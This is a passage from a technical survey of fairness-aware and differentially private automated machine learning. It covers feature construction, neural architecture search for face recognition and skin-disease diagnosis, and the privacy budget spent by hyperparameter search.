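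A weighted objective can also include causal information. In *A Multi-Component Reward Function with Policy Gradient for Automated Feature Selection* (2025), a program learns by trial and error which features to add or drop. Its reward is a measure of accuracy, minus penalties for features known to be biased and for features linked to them in a causal graph. The penalties depend on the inputs, not on measured differences in decisions, so the program can select a proxy missing from the graph without penalty.

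### Building new features from biased ones

Deleting a biased column also discards whatever legitimate information it held. In *Automated Feature Engineering for Algorithmic Fairness*, Salazar, Neutatz and Abedjan (2021) try to recover that information with a system, FairExp, that builds new features from existing columns using sums, products, logarithms and group averages. This turned the 21 columns of German Credit into about 7,500 candidate features. FairExp adds features that improve the F1 score, starting with the simplest, then removes features where doing so improves fairness. Finally, it picks a subset from the Pareto front of all those it tried, using the user's weights, which are equal by default.

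Each cell in the table gives the F1 score followed by the fairness score, both out of 100. The fairness score compares the odds of a favourable prediction between groups, among people with the same admissible features. "Columns dropped" means the researchers deleted the sensitive attribute and, on the Adult dataset, marital status.

| Dataset | All columns | Columns dropped | Reweighted records | FairExp |
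|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 68 / 22 | 61 / 87 | 63 / 85 | 64 / 81 |
| COMPAS | 66 / 52 | 66 / 89 | 65 / 4 | 67 / 91 |
| German Credit | 78 / 70 | 78 / 83 | 83 / 80 | 81 / 100 |

FairExp had a higher F1 score than simple deletion on all three datasets, but only by one to three points. On Adult, FairExp took about 45 hours, while deletion and reweighting took about nine seconds each. Its fairness score on Adult also varied widely between data splits. Reweighting did about as well as FairExp on Adult but failed badly on COMPAS.

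Salazar and colleagues also tried adding SeqSel to guarantee that no hidden links remained. Measured fairness rose slightly on Adult but fell on the two smaller datasets, from 91 to 78 on COMPAS and from 100 to 67 on German Credit. The scores varied a lot, but adding the guarantee did not always improve measured fairness.

Constructed features are also harder to inspect. On German Credit, where age is the sensitive attribute, FairExp built a feature that gives the share of applicants above average age among those with the same number of existing credits. If that share is 60% for people with two credits, every applicant with two credits gets the value 0.60. The feature doesn't record the applicant's own age, but it turns their number of credits into an estimate of their age group. A rule that bans the age column from the final dataset would not exclude this feature.

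A similar feature on Adult assigns a number to each marital status. A flexible model can recover the status from the number unless two statuses share the same one. This may help explain why FairExp's fairness score on Adult was 91 with logistic regression but 64 with gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost. Salazar and colleagues instead attribute the difference to gradient boosting selecting its own features to maximise accuracy.

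### What leaving features out does for privacy

If the chosen model needs only 8 of 30 columns, the lender can stop collecting the other 22 for new applicants and delete them from its files. A later breach cannot expose data that the lender no longer holds. Data-protection law requires this practice, called data minimisation, in some settings. The lender can drop the columns only after the search, because the software has to examine all 30 to find the best 8.

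Using fewer columns does not provide differential privacy, because a model trained on two columns can still reveal whether a particular person was in the training data. Deleting a column may not even hide its values. In the postcode example, anyone who knows where an applicant lives can guess their group correctly 80% of the time.

Neutatz and colleagues therefore met privacy limits by using a differentially private version of each learning algorithm, and left those limits out of the distance formula. Feature selection helped these noisy models meet their other limits. In logistic regression, every extra column adds a weight that the noise can distort, so a smaller model tends to lose less accuracy. In scenarios with a privacy limit, using all columns succeeded 11% of the time and revisable forward selection succeeded 78% of the time, although these figures seem to come from only about nine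 scenarios. Choosing columns by their scores on the same private records can leak information unless the selection itself is private.

Minimisation can also hinder fairness. A lender that deletes group membership from its files can no longer calculate approval rates by group, so it cannot tell whether postcode is acting as a proxy for group membership. It can avoid this by keeping the attribute in a separate, restricted file for measuring disparity and excluding it from the model's inputs.

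## Neural architecture search under fairness and privacy limits

A neural network builds its own features from the pixels of a photograph, which has no race or gender column that a designer could delete. The network's architecture helps determine which features it can build. Neural architecture search varies the architecture, so it can also look for architectures that treat groups more equally or lose less accuracy to the noise added for privacy.

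### Why structure might matter, and why testing it is expensive

Two networks with the same overall accuracy can fail on different people. Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn in *The Larger The Fairer?* that the most accurate candidates usually achieve their accuracy by favoring the majority group. Some bias may exist before training. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Sukthanker and colleagues (2022) cite an earlier finding that face-recognition networks with random weights show the same kinds of bias as trained ones. Since the untrained networks have learned nothing from data, their bias could plausibly come from their architecture or from the test photographs.

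Researchers can measure an architecture's disparity only after training it, and they have to train it several times from different random starts because some architectures give very different results each time. Dooley and colleagues used 88,493 GPU hours, or about ten years on a single GPU. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) report in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* that one pass through the data takes 10 to 30 times as long in private training as in ordinary training. The noise added in private training also makes the results vary more between runs.

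### Comparing 29 face-recognition architectures

Dooley and colleagues studied face identification, in which a system searches a large gallery for the person in a given photo. They used gender-balanced subsets of two standard collections, CelebA (over 200,000 images of 10,177 people) and VGGFace2 (3.1 million images of 9,131 people). The labels record perceived gender.

Error is the share of photos whose closest match is somebody else. The main fairness metric, rank disparity, also reflects how badly a match fails. A photo's rank is the number of images of other people that match it more closely than any image of the same person does, so a correct match has rank 0.

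rank disparity = | average rank for men − average rank for women |

The team also measured the gap in accuracy, and how far the men-to-women ratios of accuracy, rank and error were from 1.

They first trained 29 existing architectures with 9 to 13 combinations of settings each, for 355 runs in all. Among runs with an error below 0.3, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2. Picking the most accurate network is therefore an unreliable way to get a fair one. The Dual Path Network (DPN) had the lowest error on both datasets and lay on both Pareto fronts, so the team built its search around it.

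### Searching structure and settings together

A DPN repeats a block of three operations. The search could fill each position with any of nine convolutions (filters that slide across the image), which gives 9³ = 729 possible blocks. It also chose the loss function, the optimiser and the learning rate, because the best settings had differed between architectures. Candidates first trained for 25 passes through the data, and the promising ones trained for up to 100. The search treated error and rank disparity as two objectives, like the multi-objective methods described earlier.

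This produced three networks for CelebA and one for VGGFace2. The researchers retrained each network from three random starts and measured it on test data. They compared these networks with leading existing ones, with and without three standard mitigation methods for face identification. "Flipped" randomly changes some training labels in the group that the system recognises better. "Angular" sets different margins for different groups during training, to separate the faces of the disadvantaged group more clearly. SensitiveNets trains an extra network to remove sensitive information from the features. Each cell gives the error in per cent, then the rank disparity, for models trained on VGGFace2. SMAC_301 is the network that the search found.

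| Mitigation | SMAC_301 | DPN | ReXNet | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66 / 0.23 | 3.56 / 0.27 | 4.09 / 0.27 | 5.47 / 0.38 |
| Flipped | 4.95 / 0.18 | 5.87 / 0.32 | 5.73 / 0.45 | 5.75 / 0.44 |
| Angular | 4.14 / 0.25 | 6.06 / 0.36 | 5.47 / 0.26 | 5.23 / 0.25 |
| SensitiveNets | 6.20 / 0.41 | 4.76 / 0.34 | 4.75 / 0.25 | 5.03 / 0.30 |

SMAC_301 without mitigation beat every mitigated version of the existing networks on both measures. All three mitigation methods made DPN less accurate and less fair. It is unclear whether SMAC_301 is more accurate than unmitigated DPN, because DPN's error is 3.56% in the table, lower than SMAC_301's, but 3.98% in the paper's results for the other four metrics.

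On CelebA, the three searched networks had errors of 3.2% to 4.1% and rank disparities of about 2. The existing ArcFace model had an error of 11.3% and a disparity of 4.6, and mitigation brought its disparity no lower than 2.7. This baseline may be weak, since the paper elsewhere gives ArcFace an error of 4.35% on the same dataset. Adding label flipping to one of the searched networks cut its rank disparity from 2.18 to 0.03. In the other two, it more than doubled the disparity and pushed the error above 12%, so any combination of search and mitigation needs to be tested.

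A low rank disparity can also hide a large relative gap. SMAC_301 has an accuracy gap of 3.0 percentage points and an error of 3.66%. If the test set contains equal numbers of men and women, the reported metrics imply errors of about 2.2% for men and 5.2% for women, so the network fails on women more than twice as often as on men.

These results also don't isolate the effect of architecture. The search tuned the learning rate freely, whereas the existing networks had only a few fixed learning rates, so some of the improvement may come from better training settings. The source of the improvement matters a good deal for the paper's larger claim that bias is inherent in architectures, though it hardly matters to someone who only needs a good model.

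### Other datasets and other attributes

The researchers next tested the trained networks on six other face datasets without retraining them. The networks found by the search were more accurate than the existing ones on all six. On AgeDB, for example, SMAC_301 reached 80.0%, compared with 71.9% for the best DPN.

The search had considered only gender, so race and age were a harder test. On a dataset with race labels, Dooley and colleagues compared the networks on five metrics for each of the two training sets. The searched networks were on the Pareto front in all ten comparisons and beat every existing network outright in five. They also compared accuracy across four age groups on AgeDB. The largest gap between groups was 18.8 percentage points for SMAC_301 and 21.1 to 28.9 points for the existing networks trained on the same data. The advantage carried over, but a gap of nearly 19 points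 is still a serious failure for people in the worst-served group.

### Do fairer networks hide the protected attribute?

To explain the result, the team froze the trained networks and trained a small classifier to predict gender from the features in their last two layers. If gender is easy to predict from those features, the network may be using it to tell faces apart.

| Network | Gender accuracy, last layer | Gender accuracy, second-to-last layer |
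|---|---|---|
| Three DPN versions | 86.0% to 90.7% | 93.8% to 95.5% |
| SMAC_301 | 70.0% | 68.2% |

Gender was much harder to recover from SMAC_301, although the classifier still did better than chance. The explanation fits the earlier results, but the evidence for it comes from one searched network and three versions of one existing design, and doesn't show that hiding gender caused the smaller disparity.

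*MoENAS* (Mecharbat, Marchisio and colleagues, 2025), which searches for networks for small devices, suggests that the opposite arrangement can also work. Some layers in these networks contain several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each feature to one of them. In the fairest network found, images of people with similar skin tones tended to take the same route. That network evidently uses information related to skin tone, and the team believes this specialisation helps it serve each group better. Low separability may be one way to reduce disparity, but a search that required it could reject good candidates.

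### Skin disease and small devices

Phones and cheap medical devices need small, fast networks, which adds another limit to the search. FaHaNa, the system that Sheng and colleagues built, searches for networks that diagnose five skin diseases from photographs. Most of its images show light skin. The unfairness score adds up how far each group's accuracy lies from the overall accuracy, and every candidate earns a reward:

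reward = accuracy − unfairness, if the candidate is fast enough and accurate enough; otherwise −1

FaHaNa requires networks to meet thresholds for speed and accuracy, but fairness is only one term in a weighted objective, so it can select an accurate network despite a large gap between groups. It estimates a network's speed from timings of the individual blocks, so it can reject a slow candidate without training it.

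To save more time, Sheng and colleagues froze the early layers, which responded similarly to light and dark skin, and searched only the later ones. This cut the number of possible networks from 10¹⁹ to 10⁹ and, under a relaxed speed limit, the search time from 177 hours to 66. But freezing may also exclude useful designs. *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset* (2024), which searches over data handling, training and structure together, reports that varying the blocks at both the beginning and end of a network can improve fairness.

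The smallest FaHaNa network had less than a fifth as many weights as MobileNetV2, a standard compact network, and ran almost six times as fast on a Raspberry Pi. Its unfairness score was 0.197, compared with 0.233 for MobileNetV2, which the paper reports as a 15% improvement in fairness. This improvement reflects a rise in accuracy on dark skin from 58.0% to 61.7%. The evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the savings in size and speed, because every dark-skin accuracy in the results is a multiple of 1/81, which suggests that the test set had only 81 such images. If so, the network classified just three more of them correctly.

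Extra data helped more than the search did. Training MobileNetV2 with five times as many dark-skin images lowered its unfairness score to 0.153, well below FaHaNa's score on the original data. FaHaNa's network reached 0.137 with the same extra images, so the two methods work together, but a clinic that can use only one should probably choose the extra data.

Mecharbat and colleagues worked on a simpler task, deciding whether an image contains a person. They trained 127 candidates, which took about 299 hours of processor time, and used quick statistical models to predict the accuracy, fairness and robustness of the rest. Across ten skin tones, the gap in accuracy between the lightest and darkest averaged 14.1 percentage points for existing small networks. It was 9.2 points for the best of them and 5.6 for the network from the search. The search objectives included test accuracy, and the skin-tone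 labels came from the test dataset. The search therefore seems to have selected networks using the same images that supplied the final figures, which would make the 5.6-point gap an underestimate.

The studies disagree about whether larger networks are fairer. Sheng and colleagues found that larger networks were generally fairer, Mecharbat and colleagues found that they had wider gaps, and Dooley and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of weights and any of their five metrics. The studies used different tasks and datasets, and it looks unsafe to build any rule about size into a search space. The question still matters to engineers who shrink networks to fit a device. *FairCompressAgent* (2026), for example, presents an agent-based system for fairness-aware compression on FPGAs, a type of reconfigurable chip.

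### "FairNAS" is about something else

FairNAS and *DASViT* (2025) use "fairness" to mean balance among the candidate operations in an architecture search, which does not involve comparing results between groups of people. Many architecture searches train one large network that contains all the candidate operations and then keep the best of them. An operation that happens to receive more training looks better than it is, so FairNAS gives every candidate equal training. *DASViT* uses "fairness regularization" to stop one type of operation, such as a connection that skips a layer, from dominating the search.

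### Architectures for private training

Network structure matters for a different reason in private training, where the total noise grows with the number of weights. If gradients are clipped to a maximum length C and the noise level is σ, the noise in a network with m weights has a total length of about σC√m. Quadrupling the number of weights therefore doubles the noise, while the most that any one record can contribute stays at C.

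Size only partly explains a network's accuracy under private training. In *DPNAS*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that networks of similar size differed widely in accuracy when trained privately, and that good results in ordinary training did not reliably predict good results in private training. They fixed the privacy budget and searched over network structures. A controller network proposes a small block of operations, and the software trains it briefly with clipping and noise, so candidates that perform badly under private training score badly. The controller then learns from their accuracy on validation data. Unusually, the search also chooses the activation functions, which transform each layer's output. The search space excludes batch normalisation, a common component, because it can use up privacy budget.

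The main test was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The figures are test accuracies in per cent, with δ = 0.00001.

| Network | Weights | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet (searched for ordinary training) | 3.3 million | 26.3 | 33.4 | 40.8 |
| EfficientNet, small version | 0.6 million | 42.0 | 49.8 | 54.6 |
| CNN-Tanh (designed by hand for private training) | 0.55 million | 38.7 | 52.7 | 59.1 |
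| DPNASNet (found by the search) | 0.5 million | 53.0 | 65.0 | 68.3 |

DPNASNet was more accurate at ε = 2 than the other networks were at ε = 3. Training the candidates privately during the search also helped. When Cheng and colleagues used ordinary training in the search and private training only at the end, the resulting networks still beat CNN-Tanh, but none matched DPNASNet.

The researchers also tried to draw design rules from the result, with mixed success. In a simple network at ε = 3, the SELU activation function gave 60.2%, compared with 51.0% for the more common ReLU. They also recommended max pooling over average pooling (two ways of shrinking an image between layers), but this is less convincing because DPNASNet scored slightly higher, 68.5%, when they replaced all its pooling with average pooling.

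Other ways of improving private training have since achieved higher accuracy than these networks. DPNASNet reached 72.6% at ε = 7.53, and Remerscheid, Ziller and colleagues (2022) reached 73.5% at ε = 7 in *SmoothNets* by combining components that had each performed well individually. Bao and Bindschaedler list two results above 81% at ε = 8, one from adding a normalisation layer to a standard network and the other from data augmentation and careful tuning. They also re-tested 11 private-training methods and found that only seven fully delivered their claimed gains in new settings. They did not re-test DPNAS or SmoothNet, so it is uncertain how well the gains from those two methods would hold up elsewhere.

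### Was the search counted in the budget?

The values of ε in the DPNAS results cover only the final training run. The search also used the private records to train candidates and choose among them, but Cheng and colleagues set its noise without regard to privacy loss because they would retrain the chosen architecture from new weights. However, the choice of architecture also depends on the records. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, treat such choices as hyperparameters, which can reveal information about individuals, and each additional run on the same data increases the privacy loss.

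Cheng and colleagues checked for leakage by testing DPNASNet with random weights. It scored 10.6%, close to guessing, which rules out an architecture that can classify the images without training. Differential privacy requires the much stronger guarantee that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of choosing any given architecture.

They acknowledge the remaining risk and suggest running the search on public data. Their results indicate that this would reduce accuracy very little. At ε = 3, a block found on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, reached 68.1% on CIFAR-10, and one found on handwritten digits reached 68.0%, compared with 68.3% for the block found on CIFAR-10 itself. If the other dataset is public, the stated ε covers everything done with the private records, provided that nobody tunes the remaining settings on them. However, hospitals or banks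 may have no public dataset that resembles their own. *DPFNAS* (2025), designed for networks of devices that train a model together, applies a privacy guarantee to the search itself, with a separate ε for each device.

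## The privacy budget and what the search itself spends

A hospital or bank with no suitable public data has to run its search on private records. Even if every candidate model trains privately, choosing the best one can reveal more than any single candidate does, so the chosen model's ε understates the total privacy loss.

### How private training adds up its cost

Private training clips each record's gradient to a maximum length C and adds Gaussian noise to the sum of each batch's gradients. Adding or removing one person's record changes that sum by at most C, and the noise has a standard deviation of σC in every direction.

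Training repeats this step many times, and each repetition uses some of the budget. Under the basic rule, called composition, budgets add up, so two computations with ε = 0.5 on the same records together satisfy ε = 1. Gaussian noise allows a tighter calculation. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses an approximation for long training runs in which privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps use about twice as much of the budget. Under another rule, called post-processing, further calculations on a private result use none of the budget, provided they do not go back to the records. A finished model can therefore score any number of new applicants with no further privacy loss for the people in the training data.

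The simplest private search treats ε as a fixed limit. The lender sets ε = 1, and the software calculates how much noise each candidate needs, given its batch size and number of steps. The search then tunes the other settings, such as the learning rate and C.

### Why the best of many private models reveals more

Papernot and Steinke use an artificial dataset to show that a single tuned setting can reveal information about people in the training data. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that here separates two classes with a straight line, on 40 points and tuned how heavily it penalised errors. After they added eight outliers to one class, the best penalty was around 8. Without the outliers, raising the penalty only made the model worse. Anyone who learned the chosen penalty could therefore infer whether the outliers were in the data.

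Those models were trained without privacy protection. Private training limits what each candidate model reveals about any one person, but choosing the best candidate can multiply the leak. Suppose a training run produces a useless model with probability 0.10 without a certain person's record and 0.27 with it. The ratio is about e (2.72), the most that ε = 1 allows. The best of exactly 100 runs is useless only if all 100 are, so her record changes the probability of that outcome by a factor of about e¹⁰⁰. Differential privacy with δ = 0 must cover every possible outcome, even one this unlikely, so the search as a whole satisfies only ε = 100.

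Now suppose the search stops after each run with probability 0.01, so it still averages 100 runs. If the winner is useless, the search most likely stopped after one run. The probability of a useless winner is 0.0011 without the person and 0.0037 with her, a factor of only 3.4. Since early stopping can also explain a bad winner, an observer learns much less about her from the result.

### How a random number of runs limits the cost

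In *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, Liu and Talwar (2018) turned random stopping into a general method. The search picks a candidate at random from a list, trains it with budget ε and records its score. It then stops with probability γ and otherwise picks again. When it stops, it releases only the best result.

Their proof is short. For a particular output x, let p be the probability that a single run produces x, p₀ the probability that a run scores higher than x, and p₁ = p₀ + p. After j runs, x wins if no run has beaten it and at least one has produced it, which has probability (1 − p₀)ʲ − (1 − p₁)ʲ. Averaging over the possible numbers of runs gives

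P(x wins) = Σⱼ γ(1 − γ)ʲ⁻¹ · [(1 − p₀)ʲ − (1 − p₁)ʲ] = γp / ([γ + (1 − γ)p₀] · [γ + (1 − γ)p₁])

Each of p, p₀ and p₁ is the probability of some outcome of one private run, so adding or removing a person changes it by a factor of at most e^ε. The numerator and the two brackets can therefore each change by a factor of at most e^ε, and the whole expression by at most e^(3ε). The search therefore satisfies 3ε-differential privacy, however small γ is and however many runs the search makes on average.

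A lender that knows what score it needs can reduce the privacy loss. If the search stops at the first candidate that reaches a target, the probability of releasing x is p divided by the probability that a run reaches the target. Changing one person's record changes each of these two probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε, so the privacy loss is at most 2ε. The target could combine both kinds of limit, for example an error of at most 0.17 and a disparity of at most 0.05. If no candidate can reach the target, the search never stops, so Liu and Talwar add a small chance of stopping after each run, which slightly increases the privacy loss.

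Papernot and Steinke reduced the cost without requiring a target. They draw the number of runs from a family of distributions with a parameter η and prove a total of (2 + η)ε. Setting η = 1 gives Liu and Talwar's stopping rule (the geometric distribution), while η = 0 gives the logarithmic distribution. For an average of 100 runs at ε = 1, the totals are:

| Number of runs | Total ε | Chance of ten runs or fewer |
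|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Random, geometric | 3 | 10% |
| Random, logarithmic | 2 | 45% |

The logarithmic version uses less of the privacy budget but often ends before finding a good model. Values of η below zero bring the bound under 2ε, but Papernot and Steinke found that η = −0.5 did very poorly for the same reason. Liu and Talwar had already shown that any general method that is even modestly useful must use about 2ε.

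These multiples assume δ = 0, which private training of neural networks does not achieve. For δ > 0, Papernot and Steinke derive bounds using Rényi differential privacy, a version of the guarantee that accounts for Gaussian noise more tightly. Under these bounds, the privacy loss grows slowly, with the logarithm of the average number of runs. They also tried drawing the number of runs from a Poisson distribution, which rarely gives a value far from its average. When they tuned the learning rate of a network that recognises handwritten digits, repeating the search 500 times, the Poisson version gave the best accuracy for a given total privacy budget.

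### What has to stay hidden

Liu and Talwar's proof assumes that an attacker sees only the final output. A leaderboard of every candidate's score violates this assumption, as does a Pareto front that shows many candidates. Software that releases either one must count every run behind it against the privacy budget. Fairness reviews create the same problem, because a reviewer may want to see the rejected candidates and their disparities, which the lender must withhold for the 2ε and 3ε bounds to hold.

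The number of runs must also stay secret, although a cloud bill or log file may reveal it. Even the running time of a single private training run can leak information about the training data. In *MammothDP*, Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees with ε = 0.1 on datasets of about three records. Using the running time alone, their attack detected one extra record 29% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 0.2%. If the attacker had seen only the model, ε = 0.1 would have limited the detection rate to about 0.22% at the same false alarm rate. They rewrote the training code so that its timing depends much less on the records, but they note that no system can remove this leak entirely, because a larger dataset takes longer to process.

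A search that trains privately but compares exact accuracies on validation data still leaks information about the people in that data. It can reduce this leak by adding noise to the accuracies. If the validation and training records belong to different people, this noise does not use up the training budget, because each person's data enters only one of the two computations.

### Letting the search choose ε

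The theorems above apply only when every candidate has the same ε, but organisations often start from the accuracy they need and ask how much privacy they can keep. A simple method is to start with a small ε and double it until a model is accurate enough. If the smallest sufficient ε is 1.1 and the search tries 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, it uses a total ε of 3.75. *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) puts the worst case at about four times the smallest sufficient ε.

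Their own method includes ε among the settings it searches and uses about twice the ε of the winning candidate. Suppose the candidates use ε = 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and the one with ε = 1 wins. The search has then spent about 2, even if it also trained the candidate with ε = 4, whereas adding up all four values would give 7.5.

The method first draws a secret whole number k, usually a small one. Each candidate takes part with probability e^(−εᵢk), where εᵢ is its own budget, so a large k excludes the less private candidates more often. The search releases the best result among the candidates that took part. In the proof, raising k by one offsets the effect of one person's record and changes the probability of k by a factor of e^ε′, where ε′ is a small extra budget the user chooses. The winner's chance of taking part and its chance of producing the released output each change by a factor of at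 most e^εᵢ, so the total privacy budget used is 2εᵢ + ε′.

Saving privacy budget this way can require a lot of computing. Suppose a candidate run at ε = 1 gives a good model one time in ten. An ordinary random search needs 29 runs of it for a 95% chance of finding a good model. For the theorem to guarantee the same chance, the list must contain 1,476 repeats of that candidate if ε′ = 1, and 59,023 if ε′ = 0.5. The search skips some of these repeats at random, and fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

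The guarantee is also weaker than a fixed limit. The lender learns how much of the privacy budget it has used only after the search, and the strongest guarantee it can give customers in advance is about twice the largest ε on the list, or 8 in this example. A score based on accuracy alone would usually favour the candidate with the largest ε, since it trains with the least noise. Ghazi and colleagues suggest scoring candidates on both ε and whether the model is accurate enough, so that the search can select the most private of the adequate models.

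Users who prefer to see the whole trade-off before they choose can run a multi-objective search that minimises error and ε together and returns a Pareto front, much like the fronts for fairness and accuracy. Viewing this front uses privacy budget, unlike viewing a fairness front, because every point comes from the private records. Computing the front from similar public data, if any exists, avoids this.

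### Searches that learn from earlier runs

Bayesian optimisation violates another condition of the theorems. Liu and Talwar's formula multiplies the same probability j times, which is valid only if every run draws its candidate the same way, regardless of earlier results. A Bayesian search uses the first score to choose the second candidate, so one person's record can affect the first score and, through it, every later choice. Papernot and Steinke state that their results cover only random search. FairBO, CAML and most of the other searches described so far would therefore need a different analysis.

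The search can still learn from earlier runs if it makes every score private and counts each one against the privacy budget. Choosing the next candidate from those scores is then post-processing, which uses no more of the budget. *DP-ES* (2026) does this for an evolutionary search over prompts for language models. It adds noise to each score, keeps the best prompts and varies them to make new ones. Its user guide recommends starting with six candidates and three rounds, since each additional candidate or round increases the total privacy loss.

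With Gaussian noise, the total privacy loss grows more slowly than the sum of the losses from each run. *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026) estimates that fitting k models uses about √k times as much privacy budget as fitting one. By that estimate, an adaptive search can make four runs with twice the budget of a single run, or nine with three times the budget, whereas a random search can average 100 runs with roughly the same budget. An adaptive search is therefore worthwhile only if it chooses its few candidates much better.

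Koskela, Redberg and Wang (2024), in *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection*, cite a finding by Mohapatra and colleagues that, for a reasonable number of candidates, counting the privacy loss of every run with modern methods often gives a tighter bound on the total than Liu and Talwar's method. Bao and Bindschaedler's DP-HyPO framework adjusts how it samples candidates based on earlier runs and still gives a privacy guarantee for the whole search.

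*Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning using Local Bayesian Optimization* (Sopa, 2025) introduces DP-GIBO, which searches near the current settings instead of modelling the whole search space. It uses a Gaussian process to estimate which small change would improve the score, adds noise for privacy and moves in that direction. DP-GIBO found better settings than non-private random search when there were many hyperparameters to tune, but its local search may miss a better region elsewhere.

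In *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing*, Chaturvedi, Henzinger and Upadhyay (2026) study searches that test candidates one after another and stop at the first with a high enough chance of success. Their method lets the search choose later candidates and thresholds in response to earlier rejections, and it works with any total privacy budget, but its decisions are coarse. If each training run may use a tenth of the total budget and the user wants 95% confidence, their formula implies that the tenth candidate is sure to pass if at least half of its runs succeed, but sure to fail only if fewer than about one in 200 do. They also prove that no method can avoid this general kind of gap between the two rates.

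### Measured leakage and tighter bounds

A bound of 2ε or 3ε limits how much a search can leak but doesn't show how much a real search leaks. Xiang and colleagues measured the actual leakage by attacking the tuning procedure. They ran it many times, with or without one particular record, and had an attacker guess after each run whether the record was present. The attacker's error rates give a lower limit on the true ε.

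In the most realistic version, the search used ordinary image data and an ordinary validation score. The attacker could still see every step of the winning model's training, and the researchers made the extra record as easy to detect as they could. With ε = 1 for each run, the measured leak was between 0.54 and 0.88, below the budget of a single run. Only the most extreme attack, with no other training records and a score chosen to expose the extra one, produced a leak clearly above 1.

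Xiang and colleagues also derived a better bound. The next table compares it with Papernot and Steinke's bound and with an idealised attack, again for runs at ε = 1 (δ = 0.00001). The rows differ in the distribution of the number of runs.

| Average number of runs | Leak found by attack | New bound | Earlier bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1.17 | 1.55 | 1.86 |
| 100 | 1.19 | 2.06 | 2.65 |
| 1,000 | 1.27 | 2.54 | 3.09 |
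| 2,000 | 1.29 | 3.18 | 3.99 |

For 100 runs, the true privacy loss is between 1.19, the lower bound from the attack, and 2.06, the new upper bound. Choosing the best model therefore does weaken privacy, but the loss is below the 2.65 given by the earlier analysis.

This is consistent with the finding that 2ε is the best possible in general. Xiang and colleagues constructed an artificial algorithm with ε = 1 whose best-of-many version has an ε of 2.96, just under the theorem's limit of 3. Their improvement relies on knowing that the candidates are trained with clipped gradients and Gaussian noise. A single pair of ε and δ overstates the privacy loss of such training, so they use the full curve of error rates that the best possible attacker could achieve.

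Koskela and colleagues also use more detail about each run, namely the whole curve of δ against ε. One of their formulas gives a bound on ε that rises only from 4.6 to 5.2 when the average number of runs increases from 100 to 10,000, for a simple Gaussian mechanism with σ = 4, δ = 0.000001 and geometric stopping. They also propose drawing the number of runs from a binomial distribution. With an average of 100, a binomial draw can have a standard deviation of 7, compared with 10 for Poisson and nearly 100 for geometric. The user can then plan the computing time, and the search is unlikely to end after only a few candidates.

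### Spending less on the search

Kirschte and colleagues aim for ε ≤ 0.1 and consider the usual two- to threefold increase in privacy loss from private tuning prohibitive at that level. Their system tunes only the number of trees, and does so during a single training run. Private training already produces noisy gradients at every step, so the system can use them to decide when to stop. Because this decision doesn't require accessing the records again, it adds no privacy loss under the post-processing rule. This method gave significantly better models than fixing the number of trees in advance, especially for predicting numerical values, but worse ones than choosing the best number without regard to privacy.

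Removing hyperparameters has a similar effect. Automatic clipping removes the need to tune the clipping length, and *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) extends the idea to the learning rate, so that one training run can use the entire budget. *DC-SGD* (2025) adjusts the clipping length during training, using a private estimate of gradient lengths. The paper also finds that methods with fewer settings to tune compare more favorably when the comparison includes the privacy budget used for tuning.

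Another approach is to tune one important setting privately and fix the rest. The comparison methods in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) reserve half of a budget μ for choosing the learning rate. Here μ is a measure of privacy loss for Gaussian noise, and separate costs combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

μ_total² = μ_search² + μ_training²

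If the total privacy budget is 1 and the search uses 0.5, the final training run still gets 0.87, only 13% less than the full budget. The other settings came from earlier searches. If those searches used the same private records, their privacy loss also counts toward the total.

*Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) tunes settings on proxy models and transfers them to the final model. It notes that the privacy guarantee has to cover every proxy run as well as the final one. Transfer saves computing time, but it saves privacy budget only if the proxies use less of it or train on other people's data.

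### Which budget do researchers report?

Many published values of ε leave out the privacy loss from the search. According to *DC-SGD*, "most existing work ignores the privacy cost of hyperparameter tuning", and Xiang and colleagues report that researchers still commonly tune a private algorithm exhaustively and count only a single run. DPNAS, the architecture search from the previous section, also left out the privacy loss from using private records to choose a network.

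Some recent papers openly leave the privacy loss from tuning out of their accounting. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) selects its settings on validation data without counting this loss, and explains that its guarantee covers each trained model but not the whole process. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) leaves out its tuning runs because they would add the same privacy loss for every method, and because noise in the selection would make the comparison less accurate. It adds that the resulting leak "would be unacceptable if applied to a real learning problem".

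That defence is reasonable for comparing methods on public benchmark data, where nobody's privacy is at stake, provided that every method gets the same amount of tuning. It fails if one method needs 100 runs and another needs one. A reader who applies the better-looking method to hospital records will use more of the privacy budget than the paper suggests.

Organisations adopt differential privacy because its guarantee holds against every attacker. A lender that trains 100 candidates at ε = 1 and advertises ε = 1 has not met that standard. Xiang and colleagues suggest, based on realistic attacks, that counting only one run may be safe in practice, but the failure of those attacks does not rule out a better one. Papernot and Steinke recommend stating two budgets, one for the final training run and one that includes the search. For someone auditing an automated search, the second figure matters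 more, along with the number of runs, the stopping rule and a list of everyone who saw the intermediate scores.

### When privacy noise falls on small groups

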